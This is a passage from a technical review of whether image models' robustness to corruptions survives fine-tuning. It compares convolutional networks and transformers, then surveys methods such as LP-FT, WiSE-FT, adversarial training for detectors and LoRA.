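Park and Kim compared the strength of the finest and coarsest patterns in trained networks' feature maps before and after each layer. In a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, attention layers almost always weakened the fine patterns, and the MLP layers between them strengthened those patterns again. But in the early layers, which noise reaches first, attention strengthened the fine patterns too. Whether attention acts as a low-pass filter therefore depends on its weights.

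In Swin, attention generally weakened fine patterns as well. Park and Kim also measured how much the features vary across positions, which averaging should reduce. Attention reduced this variation in most of Swin, but not near the end of the third stage, which contains half of Swin-T's blocks.

They then added random noise in narrow frequency bands to the test images. High-frequency noise hurt a ResNet more than a Vision Transformer, while low-frequency noise hurt the Vision Transformer more. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) similarly reports that removing high frequencies from ImageNet photographs reduced accuracy more for convolutional networks than for Vision Transformers.

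These results fit Swin-T's strong performance under noise when its backbone was frozen. They don't explain why Swin-T also had the smallest drop under weather corruptions on both tasks. Fog and brightness mostly cause changes that vary gradually across the image, and Park and Kim found transformers vulnerable to that kind of disturbance.

Attention does not guarantee that robustness survives fine-tuning. In ImageNet-RIB, the ViT-B/16 whose pretraining began on LAION-2B kept all its attention layers through fine-tuning but lost most of its accuracy on corrupted images.

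Architecture might also matter because it affects how sharply the training loss curves around a network's weights. Park and Kim found that the loss curves less sharply for a Vision Transformer or a Swin Transformer than for a ResNet. Under the approximation Watts and colleagues use for forgetting, a network in a flatter region forgets less when its weights move a given distance. So Swin-T's robustness could be stored in its weights after all, but be harder to overwrite. This is speculative, because the weights of different architectures are not on a common scale and fine-tuning may move them by different distances.

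### How much of Swin-T's robustness came from its recipe

Yamada and Otani call Swin-T "vanilla" and say that its pretraining used no robustness method. Liu and colleagues' standard pretraining recipe nevertheless includes a lot of augmentation. It trains for 300 epochs with the AdamW optimiser and uses:

- RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations such as rotation or a change of contrast.
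- Mixup, which blends pairs of images.
- CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another.
- Random erasing, which covers part of the image.
- Stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen blocks during training.

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual ResNet-50 recipe as 100 epochs of stochastic gradient descent with no regularisation except weight decay. If Regular was trained this way, it differed from Swin-T in augmentation, optimiser and training length as well as architecture.

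RandAugment normally changes brightness and contrast, two of the fifteen test corruptions, which were deliberately left out of AugMix. RandAugment could explain part of Swin-T's advantage under weather corruptions, since that group includes brightness. A modern training recipe also made a ResNet-50 much more robust in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

Recipe and architecture together also gave Swin-T a higher clean accuracy, which by itself lowers the relative drop. Liu and colleagues report 81.3% on ImageNet, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76%. At those accuracies, the relative drops that Yamada and Otani measured on ImageNet-C, 15.1% for Swin-T and 17.3% for the ResNet-50, are losses of 12.3 and 13.1 points. If Swin-T had also lost 13.1 points, its relative drop would have been 16.2%. About half of its advantage before transfer may therefore come from dividing by a higher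 clean score.

Giving the ResNet-50 the same augmentation as the transformer gives a cleaner comparison than leaving the augmentation out. Without it, transformers overfit ImageNet and end up with much lower accuracy, according to Bai and colleagues.

Yamada and Otani adopted detection settings for Swin-T that they did not list, but Liu and colleagues do. For COCO, these are AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001, 36 epochs, and images whose shorter side varies between 480 and 800 pixels. Swin-T's detector may therefore have trained three times as long as the ResNet-50 detectors, on objects at many more sizes. The longer training would have given fine-tuning more time to overwrite what the network learned in pretraining, so not every difference in training settings favoured Swin-T.

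Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and Swin-T detectors with identical settings except for the backbone. In Cascade Mask R-CNN, a multi-stage detector, ResNet-50 scored 46.3 AP on clean images and Swin-T scored 50.5. Training Swin-T without shifting its windows lowered its score to 47.7. Liu and colleagues report only clean scores, but testing these detectors on COCO-C would remove the difference in fine-tuning recipe and show whether the shifted windows contribute to robustness.

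### Convolutional networks and transformers on equal terms

To make the comparison fair, Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters and DeiT-S, a small Vision Transformer with about 22 million, on ImageNet for 100 epochs each. The two were almost equally accurate on clean images, at 76.9% and 76.8%, so a difference in clean accuracy cannot distort the comparison.

Resistance to one kind of attack depended on data augmentation. The attack places four textured patches on an image, covering at most a tenth of it. Under this attack, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but only DeiT-S had been trained with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. When Bai and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 with RandAugment and CutMix, its accuracy under attack rose to 52.4%, erasing a 28-point gap that had appeared to come from architecture.

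Changing the ResNet-50's activation function let it match DeiT-S's accuracy under ordinary adversarial attacks. Bai and colleagues trained both networks on adversarial images, then attacked them by changing each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Under attack, the ResNet-50 had 32.3% accuracy and DeiT-S had 40.3%. When the researchers replaced the ResNet-50's ReLU activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth GELU that transformers use, its accuracy under attack rose to 40.3%. The activation function is part of the architecture, so this result supports the view that architecture affects robustness, but not the view that attention is what matters.

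For corruptions, Bai and colleagues reached a different conclusion. With each network's default recipe, DeiT-S was 9.9 points better on ImageNet-C. After further experiments, they attributed most of its advantage on unfamiliar images to the attention-based architecture and described the effect of other training choices as subtle. Among the comparisons of classifiers, this one most strongly supports Yamada and Otani's view, because the two networks were similar in size and clean accuracy. But Bai and colleagues tested the networks on altered versions of ImageNet, not after fine-tuning for a new task.

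Matching training recipes has limits, because the same recipe can suit one architecture much better than another. In the adversarial experiments, training the ResNet-50 with AdamW failed altogether, and training DeiT-S with the usual recipe for convolutional networks lowered its clean accuracy by 6.6 points.

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes that transformers are inherently more robust to unfamiliar images. Its baseline convolutional networks were less robust than DeiT, consistent with Bai and colleagues' findings, but they matched or outperformed transformers after changes to their design. If this is right, architecture matters a good deal for robustness, but the important differences aren't between convolution and attention as such. It would also make ResNet-50, which was designed years before Swin and DeiT, a poor representative of convolutional networks in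 general.

Park and Kim provide more specific evidence that averaging improves robustness. They trained Vision Transformers from scratch on CIFAR-100 with attention restricted to neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 positions. The two models had similar error rates on clean images, but the 5 by 5 model was significantly more robust on CIFAR-100-C, as one would expect if averaging over more positions suppresses more of the disturbance.

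They also replaced some of a ResNet-50's convolutional blocks with attention blocks like Swin's. With the same optimiser and augmentation, the hybrid was more accurate than ordinary convolutional networks on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images. So attention can help even on 32-by-32-pixel images, and Swin-T's design did not make its poor CIFAR-10 result in Yamada and Otani's study inevitable. Training on CIFAR-100 started from random weights, so the result supports the weaker version of step 2, that ordinary training tends to find more robust solutions in some designs than in others.

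### Augmentation narrows the gap in segmentation

Segmentation offers a closer comparison with Yamada and Otani's experiment. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network (DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone) and a transformer (SegFormer) on Cityscapes from random weights, so neither could benefit from pretraining.

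Their augmentation divides each photograph into irregular cells and gives each cell the colours and textures of a different painting. The outlines of cars and pedestrians remain, so the original pixel labels still fit, but texture becomes an unreliable clue to what an object is.

Hamscher and colleagues measured robustness as the average mean IoU on corrupted images divided by the mean IoU on clean ones, which equals one minus the relative drop. Each score is an average over three training runs. Many of their corruptions are severe, and they include noise, loss of contrast and the removal of high or low frequencies. The scores are therefore not comparable with those from ADE20K.

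| Training images | DeepLabV3+ (%) | SegFormer (%) | SegFormer's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1 | 32.5 | 5.5 |
| Restyled, best number of cells for each network | 53.9 | 57.8 | 3.9 |

SegFormer was more robust than DeepLabV3+ even without pretraining or restyled images, as the weaker version of step 2 predicts. But restyling added 26.8 points for DeepLabV3+ and 25.3 for SegFormer, about five times the original gap between them. DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, was therefore far more robust with restyling than SegFormer, a transformer, was without it.

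Clean scores fell somewhat after training on restyled images, which raises the ratio by itself, but this can explain only a small part of the gain. DeepLabV3+'s ratio doubled. A lower clean score could account for all of that only if it had halved, and Hamscher and colleagues describe the drop in clean performance as modest.

The two networks responded differently to the same augmentation. With one painting style for the whole image, DeepLabV3+ was about as robust as without any restyling, while SegFormer came close to its best result. DeepLabV3+ needed 16 cells with different styles, and SegFormer did best with one to four. If the networks had been compared only with single-style images, SegFormer, the transformer, would have appeared far more robust, and the difference might have been credited to architecture alone even though it also depends on the augmentation.

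Even the comparison on original images is not perfectly matched, because Hamscher and colleagues used MMSegmentation's standard configuration for each network, and SegFormer's training images were twice as tall as those for DeepLabV3+. They also did not fine-tune the trained networks on another dataset, so their results show that restyling can produce large gains while it is in use, but not how much of those gains would remain after further training on clean photographs.

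### An invariance that holds for any weights

The clearest case of robustness built into an architecture is the rotation invariance of some networks that classify point clouds, which are sets of points in space such as those a laser scanner records. These networks first describe each point relative to axes defined by its neighbours. This description stays the same however the object turns, so nothing the later layers learn can make the network depend on the object's orientation.

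Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, compared ten architectures, three of them rotation-invariant. Among other things, they measured how far a network's features moved when an object turned. For two of the rotation-invariant designs, RIConv and RIConv++, the movement was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The guarantee held even when training failed. Chowdhury and colleagues retrained all ten architectures with an additional loss term that rewards similar features for an object and its rotated, noisy or partly hidden copies. This made the weights of RISurConv, the third rotation-invariant design, much worse, and its clean accuracy fell from 89% to 75%. But the network was still insensitive to rotation. When they turned the test objects through full circles in ten-degree steps, its accuracy stayed between 69% and 78% at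 every angle.

Step 2 of Yamada and Otani's argument is true of these networks for rotation, but a Swin Transformer's architecture gives no comparable guarantee for snow, blur or noise. A rotation moves every point by an exact rule and destroys no information, so a designer can build a network that cancels it. Snow hides parts of the scene, and its effect on the image follows no such rule.

The three rotation-invariant designs, however, were among the least robust to noise in four of the five datasets that Chowdhury and colleagues used. Noise shifts the neighbouring points, which tilts the axes and distorts the whole description. A design that guarantees robustness to one kind of change can make a network more fragile to another, which may be relevant to Swin-T's uneven results across tasks and corruption groups.

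Much of this difference disappeared with training. Chowdhury and colleagues retrained the networks with the additional loss term and tested them on ModelNet40-C, which applies fifteen corruptions to point clouds of everyday objects. Over three training runs, RIConv++ averaged 82.1% accuracy and the ordinary PointNet++ averaged 82.3%. Accuracy rose by 10 to 13 points on the two corruptions that hide parts of an object, which resembled the partly hidden copies in training, but changed much less on most others.

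The ordinary networks could also learn to tolerate rotation when Chowdhury and colleagues retrained five of them with a wider range of rotations. The best, PointMLP, was still on average 3.7 points less accurate than RIConv++ across all the angles tested, and the clean accuracy of another, DGCNN, fell from 95.0% to 84.7%. All these networks were tested on the object categories they had learned. Fine-tuning them on upright objects from new categories would directly test the difference between built-in and trained robustness, because the rotation-invariant networks would necessarily stay invariant, while the others could lose the tolerance they had learned.

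## Ways of keeping robustness while every layer is tuned

A team that wants the clean accuracy of full fine-tuning can still try to keep its backbone's robustness by taking smaller update steps, adding augmented images to the new training set, holding the weights near their pretrained values, or starting from a backbone whose robustness is harder to remove. Some of these methods lower clean performance so much that the model also gets worse on corrupted images.

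### Smaller steps

The simplest change is a lower learning rate. Yamada and Otani tried this by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 at three learning rates, with the same amount of computation for each. The network had been pretrained with PRIME, an augmentation method that corrupts training images and, unlike ANT and AugMix, doesn't change the training loss.

| Task | Highest rate | Middle rate | Lowest rate |
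|---|---|---|---|
| COCO: learning rate | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| COCO: relative drop (%) | 22.3 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| ADE20K: learning rate | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| ADE20K: relative drop (%) | 29.7 | 30.8 | 26.1 |

Yamada and Otani think this partly confirms that small steps retain robustness, but the evidence is weak. On COCO, cutting the learning rate fourfold made the drop half a point smaller, with one run per rate. On ADE20K, the drop rose before it fell. They also didn't train Regular at the lower rates, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the robust pretraining.

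Clean scores fell as the rate fell, and on COCO the corrupted scores fell too. The COCO detector trained at the lowest rate could have lost only about 0.2 AP on clean images and still matched the highest rate on corrupted ones. On ADE20K, the model trained at the lowest rate could have lost about 5% of its clean score and still matched it, so the lowest rate may have improved the corrupted score there.

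Some of the drop in clean accuracy probably comes from undertraining, because the new head also learned more slowly and had no extra training time. Li, Chen and Hu avoided this problem by lowering only the backbone's learning rate, which improved scores on both clean and attacked inputs in their adversarial fine-tuning.

### PRIME during fine-tuning

Adding altered images during training restores the penalty for relying on fragile features, which training only on clean images removes. Yamada and Otani therefore also applied PRIME during fine-tuning. They left out its geometric distortions because these would have moved objects away from their bounding boxes and pixel labels.

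With the PRIME-pretrained ResNet-50, this worked on ADE20K. The relative drop fell from 29.7% to 25.3%, corrupted mean IoU rose from 28.6 to 30.6, and clean mean IoU rose slightly, from 40.6 to 40.9. On COCO, the relative drop fell by only about one point, from 22.3% to 21.2%, while clean AP fell from 36.4 to 31.5. Corrupted AP, which the augmentation was meant to improve, also fell, from 28.3 to 24.8.

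Yamada and Otani used PRIME's default settings, which were designed for ImageNet, and suggest that tuning them more carefully might help. Training length may also matter. If the detectors trained for MMDetection's usual 12 epochs, they had little time to learn from harder images.

They repeated the experiment with other backbones. The table compares these relative drops with those from ordinary fine-tuning. Swin-T has two values on ADE20K because the paper reports two.

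| Pretrained backbone | COCO, ordinary (%) | COCO, PRIME (%) | ADE20K, ordinary (%) | ADE20K, PRIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 26.5 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 28.2 |
| DeepAug+ | 21.8 | 21.1 | 21.4 | 25.4 |
| PRIME | 22.3 | 21.2 | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| Swin-T | 18.1 | 17.4 | 15.3 or 20.1 | 16.9 |

Swin-T still had the smallest drop on both tasks when every model was fine-tuned with PRIME, and it also had the best clean and corrupted scores.

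The two ADE20K columns may not be comparable, as Regular's larger drop with PRIME suggested. DeepAug+ also appears to get four points worse with PRIME, while the PRIME-pretrained network gets four points better. With ordinary fine-tuning, the PRIME-pretrained network has a larger drop than Regular, which is odd for a backbone trained to be robust. These results would make sense if the supplementary ADE20K experiments, which supply every PRIME figure, used a harsher test than the main ones.

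Comparisons within the PRIME columns are safer. There, DeepAug+ leads Regular by 5.4 points on COCO and 2.8 on ADE20K, close to its leads of 4.7 and 3.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. So robust pretraining still helped when fine-tuning used augmentation, at least in these single runs.

### Det-AdvProp

Chen and colleagues had more success with adversarial images. A detector's loss has a classification part, $L_{\text{cls}}$, and a localisation part, $L_{\text{loc}}$, which measures errors in the boxes. For each training image $x$, Det-AdvProp computes two adversarial versions:

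$$\hat x_{\text{cls}}=\mathcal P\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{cls}})\big),\qquad \hat x_{\text{loc}}=\mathcal P\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{loc}})\big).$$

Each pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\mathcal P$ keeps the total change within $\epsilon$. Det-AdvProp keeps whichever version of the image gives the higher total loss. The detector then trains on the clean and adversarial images together, as in AdvProp. Training takes more compute, but the detector runs as fast as an ordinary one.

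Chen and colleagues tested this on six sizes of EfficientDet. The table gives AP without and with Det-AdvProp.

| Detector | Clean COCO | COCO-C | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 34.3 → 34.7 | 21.4 → 22.2 | 37.6 → 36.0 |
| D1 | 40.2 → 40.5 | 24.4 → 25.6 | 39.3 → 36.8 |
| D2 | 43.5 → 43.8 | 26.7 → 27.6 | 38.6 → 37.0 |
| D3 | 46.8 → 47.6 | 28.8 → 30.8 | 38.5 → 35.3 |
| D4 | 49.3 → 49.8 | 30.1 → 32.8 | 38.9 → 34.1 |
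| D5 | 51.3 → 51.8 | 31.4 → 33.7 | 38.8 → 34.9 |

Both scores improved at every size, but Chen and colleagues chose the attack type that gave the best clean score. For D0 to D2, this was a milder attack that pushes the detector towards random wrong labels. The stronger attack, which raises the loss on the correct answer, gave D1 and D2 larger gains on COCO-C but lowered the clean scores of all three detectors by 0.1 to 0.3 AP.

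D3 to D5 improved on all fifteen corruptions, and the largest improvements were on noise, with gains of over 4 AP for Gaussian and shot noise. Applying AutoAugment during fine-tuning instead raised COCO-C scores by only 0.4 to 1.4 AP. Combining the two methods gave the largest gain, 3.8 AP.

The rule for choosing between the two adversarial images seems to matter little for robustness. Attacking the classification loss alone came within 0.3 AP of the full method on COCO-C for D3, D4 and D5.

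RetinaNet, a detector with an ordinary ResNet-50 backbone, gives the most relevant result for backbones like those in Yamada and Otani's study. Det-AdvProp raised its clean score from 35.6 to 36.1 AP and its COCO-C score from 17.8 to 19.7, which cut the relative drop from 50.0% to 45.4%. This reduction is about the size of the advantage that DeepAug+ kept on COCO, although the DeepAug+ figure probably comes from milder corruptions.

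### Real artefacts in pathology images

Augmentation during fine-tuning can work without changing the backbone. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to separate tumour from surrounding tissue in microscope images. They pasted real artefacts, such as tissue folds, pen marks and air bubbles, onto half of the training images. They tested the model on images in which artefacts from other slides covered about 30% of the area.

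The researchers first trained the model with the backbone frozen. In a second stage, they either kept it frozen or trained it at a tenth of the head's learning rate. The table gives the Dice score under the artefacts. This score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas.

| Backbone in the second stage | Without artefact training | With artefact training | Average gain |
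|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.823 | 0.884 | 0.061 |
| Trainable | 0.836 | 0.896 | 0.059 |

The gain was nearly the same with a fixed backbone as with a trainable one, so a head of 12 million parameters could learn most of this tolerance without changes to the 303 million in the backbone. With the trainable backbone, the clean score stayed at 0.914. Erasing random patches of the same shapes, instead of pasting in artefacts, raised the score under artefacts only to 0.852.

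Parreño Centeno and colleagues ran three random seeds and treat the comparison as descriptive. They also tested on the same kinds of artefacts they used in training, which the rules of ImageNet-C forbid. The result is encouraging for a laboratory that knows which defects to expect, but it is weaker evidence about unforeseen corruptions.

### Training the head first

LP-FT, short for linear probing then fine-tuning, limits feature distortion by training the new head before the rest of the network.

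Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, tested this on the fifteen common corruptions. For CIFAR-10 and Living-17 they used ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and for a dataset of sketches they used a CLIP ResNet-50. Each arrow goes from clean to corrupted accuracy, in percent, averaged over three runs.

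| Dataset | Frozen backbone | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4 → 69.1 | 95.4 → 74.3 | 94.4 → 69.2 |
| Sketches | 89.1 → 60.2 | 76.1 → 51.9 | 89.9 → 63.4 |
| Living-17 | 95.2 → 70.1 | 95.2 → 70.1 | 96.4 → 74.3 |

LP-FT performed best on sketches and Living-17, with no loss of clean accuracy on either. On CIFAR-10, it was one point less accurate than full fine-tuning on clean images and five points less accurate on corrupted ones. The sketch comparison overstates LP-FT's advantage because full fine-tuning failed to learn that task properly. The relative drop in accuracy on sketches was 31.9% for full fine-tuning and 29.4% for LP-FT, a much smaller gap than the one between their accuracies.

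LP-FT barely changed the backbone on the datasets where it helped. On a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged features, it scored 0.99 on Living-17 and 0.92 on sketches, but only 0.79 on CIFAR-10. Trivedi and colleagues also needed very low learning rates and frozen batch normalisation to get acceptable LP-FT results on Living-17 and sketches, so the benefit of LP-FT is hard to separate from that of low learning rates.

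The CIFAR-10 row may also help explain Yamada and Otani's puzzling result for that dataset. In this row, the frozen backbone had a larger relative drop than the fully tuned one, 24.4% against 22.1%. If the same was true of ANT and DeepAug+, their robustness may have been of little use on CIFAR-10 from the start.

### A penalty on moving the weights

Saito, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Backbone*, adapted LP-FT to detectors and added a penalty on the distance between the backbone's weights $w$ and their pretrained values $w^{\text{pre}}$:

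$$L(w)=L_{\text{det}}(w)+\lambda\sum_i\big(w_i-w_i^{\text{pre}}\big)^2 .$$

The penalty does not apply to the head or neck. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the backbone closer to its starting weights, which limits the distance term in Watts and colleagues' approximation for forgetting.

They trained Faster R-CNN detectors on clear Cityscapes street scenes and tested them on versions with simulated fog. Each arrow goes from clean to foggy average precision (AP). JFT is Google's very large image collection.

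| Backbone and pretraining data | Frozen | Full fine-tuning | Head first | Head first, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Instagram | 28.3 → 13.9 | 33.5 → 12.8 | 34.7 → 14.8 | 34.5 → 19.3 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21K | 31.1 → 14.7 | 35.8 → 18.1 | 37.1 → 20.5 | 37.2 → 21.1 |
| EfficientNet-B2, JFT | 25.2 → 11.1 | 31.5 → 10.7 | 32.9 → 12.9 | 32.5 → 13.5 |

The ResNet-50 benefited most. Its relative drop was 61.8% after full fine-tuning and 44.1% with the penalty, and it gained 6.5 AP in fog and 1 AP on clean images. Compared with head-first training alone, the penalty lowered AP by at most 0.4 on clean street scenes and 1.1 on PASCAL VOC.

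This evidence is encouraging for the pedestrian detector in the opening example, but limited. It covers only one corruption, fog, and the training set had fewer than 3,000 images, so the backbone may have had less to learn than it would on COCO. The detectors whose heads were trained first also trained for longer overall. All of them kept their shallow layers and batch normalisation frozen.

Saito and colleagues also found that architecture affects how strongly fine-tuning pushes the weights to change, which they measured as the ratio of gradient size to weight size at the start of full fine-tuning. On PASCAL VOC this ratio was 0.31 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.05 for SENet-50, which adds squeeze-and-excitation blocks. These blocks multiply each channel by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the image. Many of these multipliers are close to 0 or 1, and Saito and colleagues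 think this blocks part of the gradient.

Smaller gradients, like a flatter loss, could make learned robustness harder to overwrite, but the protection is incomplete. EfficientNet-B2 has such blocks, yet full fine-tuning lowered its score in fog while raising its clean score by 6 AP.

### Averaging the weights afterwards

WiSE-FT leaves fine-tuning unchanged and averages the weights before and after it:

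$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} .$$

In the earlier two-weight example, the robust weights were $(0.672,\,0.160)$ and clean fine-tuning moved them to $(0.160,\,0.800)$. With $\alpha=0.5$ the average is $(0.416,\,0.480)$.

| Weights | Clean error | Corrupted error |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| Average | 0.066 | 0.296 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 0.040 | 0.680 |

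The average keeps three quarters of the improvement on clean data and has only a quarter of the damage on corrupted data, because each error grows with the square of the distance from its own best weights. A deep network's loss does not necessarily behave this way, and averaging two good networks can produce a bad one if the loss is high between them.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the method for models such as CLIP, which can classify images for a new task before any fine-tuning. The method helps less when the original model is poor at the task. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that equal averaging improved all the baselines on DomainNet, where CLIP was already strong, but made them worse on iWildCam, a wildlife-camera dataset where CLIP was weak.

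The classifiers that Hwang and colleagues averaged already had a suitable head, but an ImageNet backbone has no detection head to average with. A team could train a head on the frozen backbone, as in LP-FT, and then average that complete detector with the fully tuned one.

### Distillation and low-rank adapters

Distillation keeps a frozen copy of the robust network as a teacher and penalises the tuned network for departing from the teacher's features or outputs. With $f$ for the features and $\theta_0$ for the pretrained weights, a simple version is

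$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2 .$$

Unlike a penalty on the weights, this penalty lets the weights change as long as the features stay similar. But if $x$ is always a clean image, the two networks' features can match on clean images and still differ on snowy ones. Including altered images in $x$ would extend the penalty beyond clean images.

In LoRA, two small trainable matrices, $A$ and $B$, correct a frozen weight matrix $W_0$:

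$$W=W_0+BA .$$

If $W_0$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, where the rank $r$ is small. In a ViT-B/16, the matrix that produces a block's queries, keys and values has about 1.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 24,576 at rank 8. The correction can take fewer forms than full fine-tuning allows, but its magnitude is not limited, so LoRA can still overwrite robust behaviour.

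Recent medical studies disagree about whether LoRA protects robustness. In *MoPET*, Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three Vision Transformers on clean images from twelve medical datasets and tested them on MedMNIST-C, a corrupted version of those datasets. The corruptions are tailored to each type of image. They include stain deposits, bubbles and the black corners that a skin microscope leaves (*Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers*, 2026).

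| Backbone | LoRA, clean accuracy (%) | Full tuning, clean accuracy (%) | LoRA, points lost | Full tuning, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.0 | 82.8 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| DINO | 88.1 | 84.8 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| DINOv3 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

LoRA was more accurate than full fine-tuning on clean images with all three backbones, but with DINOv3 it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption. The comparison isn't well matched, since Doerrich and colleagues took the full fine-tuning results for CLIP and DINO from an earlier study. They also found that AdaptFormer, which likewise freezes the backbone and trains small added modules, lost 15 to 30 points to corruption, so freezing the original weights evidently doesn't guarantee robustness.

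*MedFM-Robust* (2026) found the opposite order in medical segmentation. Across 19 types of perturbation, mean IoU fell by 0.048 with LoRA and by 0.025 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also had the best scores on clean data. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) found a small adapter about as robust as full fine-tuning, or slightly more so, on three tasks and less robust on a fourth.

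LoRA's rank may explain some of the disagreement. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), full fine-tuning beat LoRA at rank 8 on a set of skin images, but LoRA won at rank 32. The differences were under 0.01 and the study did not involve common corruptions, but the results show that a single setting can change which method does better.

### Tests that start from DeepAugment, AugMix or ANT

No published study appears to test LP-FT, WiSE-FT, distillation or LoRA on a backbone trained with DeepAugment, AugMix or ANT. The backbones in the studies above mostly owe their robustness to large or varied pretraining data. Expecting these methods to also preserve robustness learned from augmentation is therefore an extrapolation.

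Yamada and Otani's PRIME experiment started from DeepAug+, but it changed the training images and left the weights unconstrained. Saito and colleagues also had a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, for which they only measured gradients. Its relative gradient was 0.57 on PASCAL VOC, almost twice that of the ordinary ResNet-50, but on Cityscapes it was slightly smaller than the ordinary model's, at 0.48 against 0.53. Saito and colleagues associate large gradients with a greater loss of robustness, so an AugMix backbone might need more protection on some tasks than on others.

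*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) started from a network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, and did not transfer it to a new task. Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics on corrupted images raised the network's ImageNet-C accuracy from 58.1% to 63.3% without changing its learned weights. Developers could apply the same correction to a fine-tuned model if they have images from the conditions it will face.

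### Making robustness more durable beforehand

A backbone's developers could also make its robustness harder to remove. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) studied this in language models with 135 million and one billion parameters. One experiment mixed some texts about music into general pretraining, then trained on the music texts alone until performance stopped improving, and finally fine-tuned on chemistry.

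Before the chemistry stage, models performed almost equally well on music whether or not they had seen music texts early. Afterwards, the models with early exposure had forgotten less. When Feng and colleagues fixed the total amount of music data, dividing it between the two earlier stages gave the best results.

The equivalent for images would be to use altered images throughout pretraining instead of adding them at the end. AugMix trained its ImageNet network on blended images starting from random weights, whereas ANT introduced noisy images only after its ResNet-50 had been trained. If the language-model result carries over, AugMix's robustness should survive fine-tuning better than ANT's. Yamada and Otani's data can't settle this, because they tested AugMix only as part of DeepAug+.
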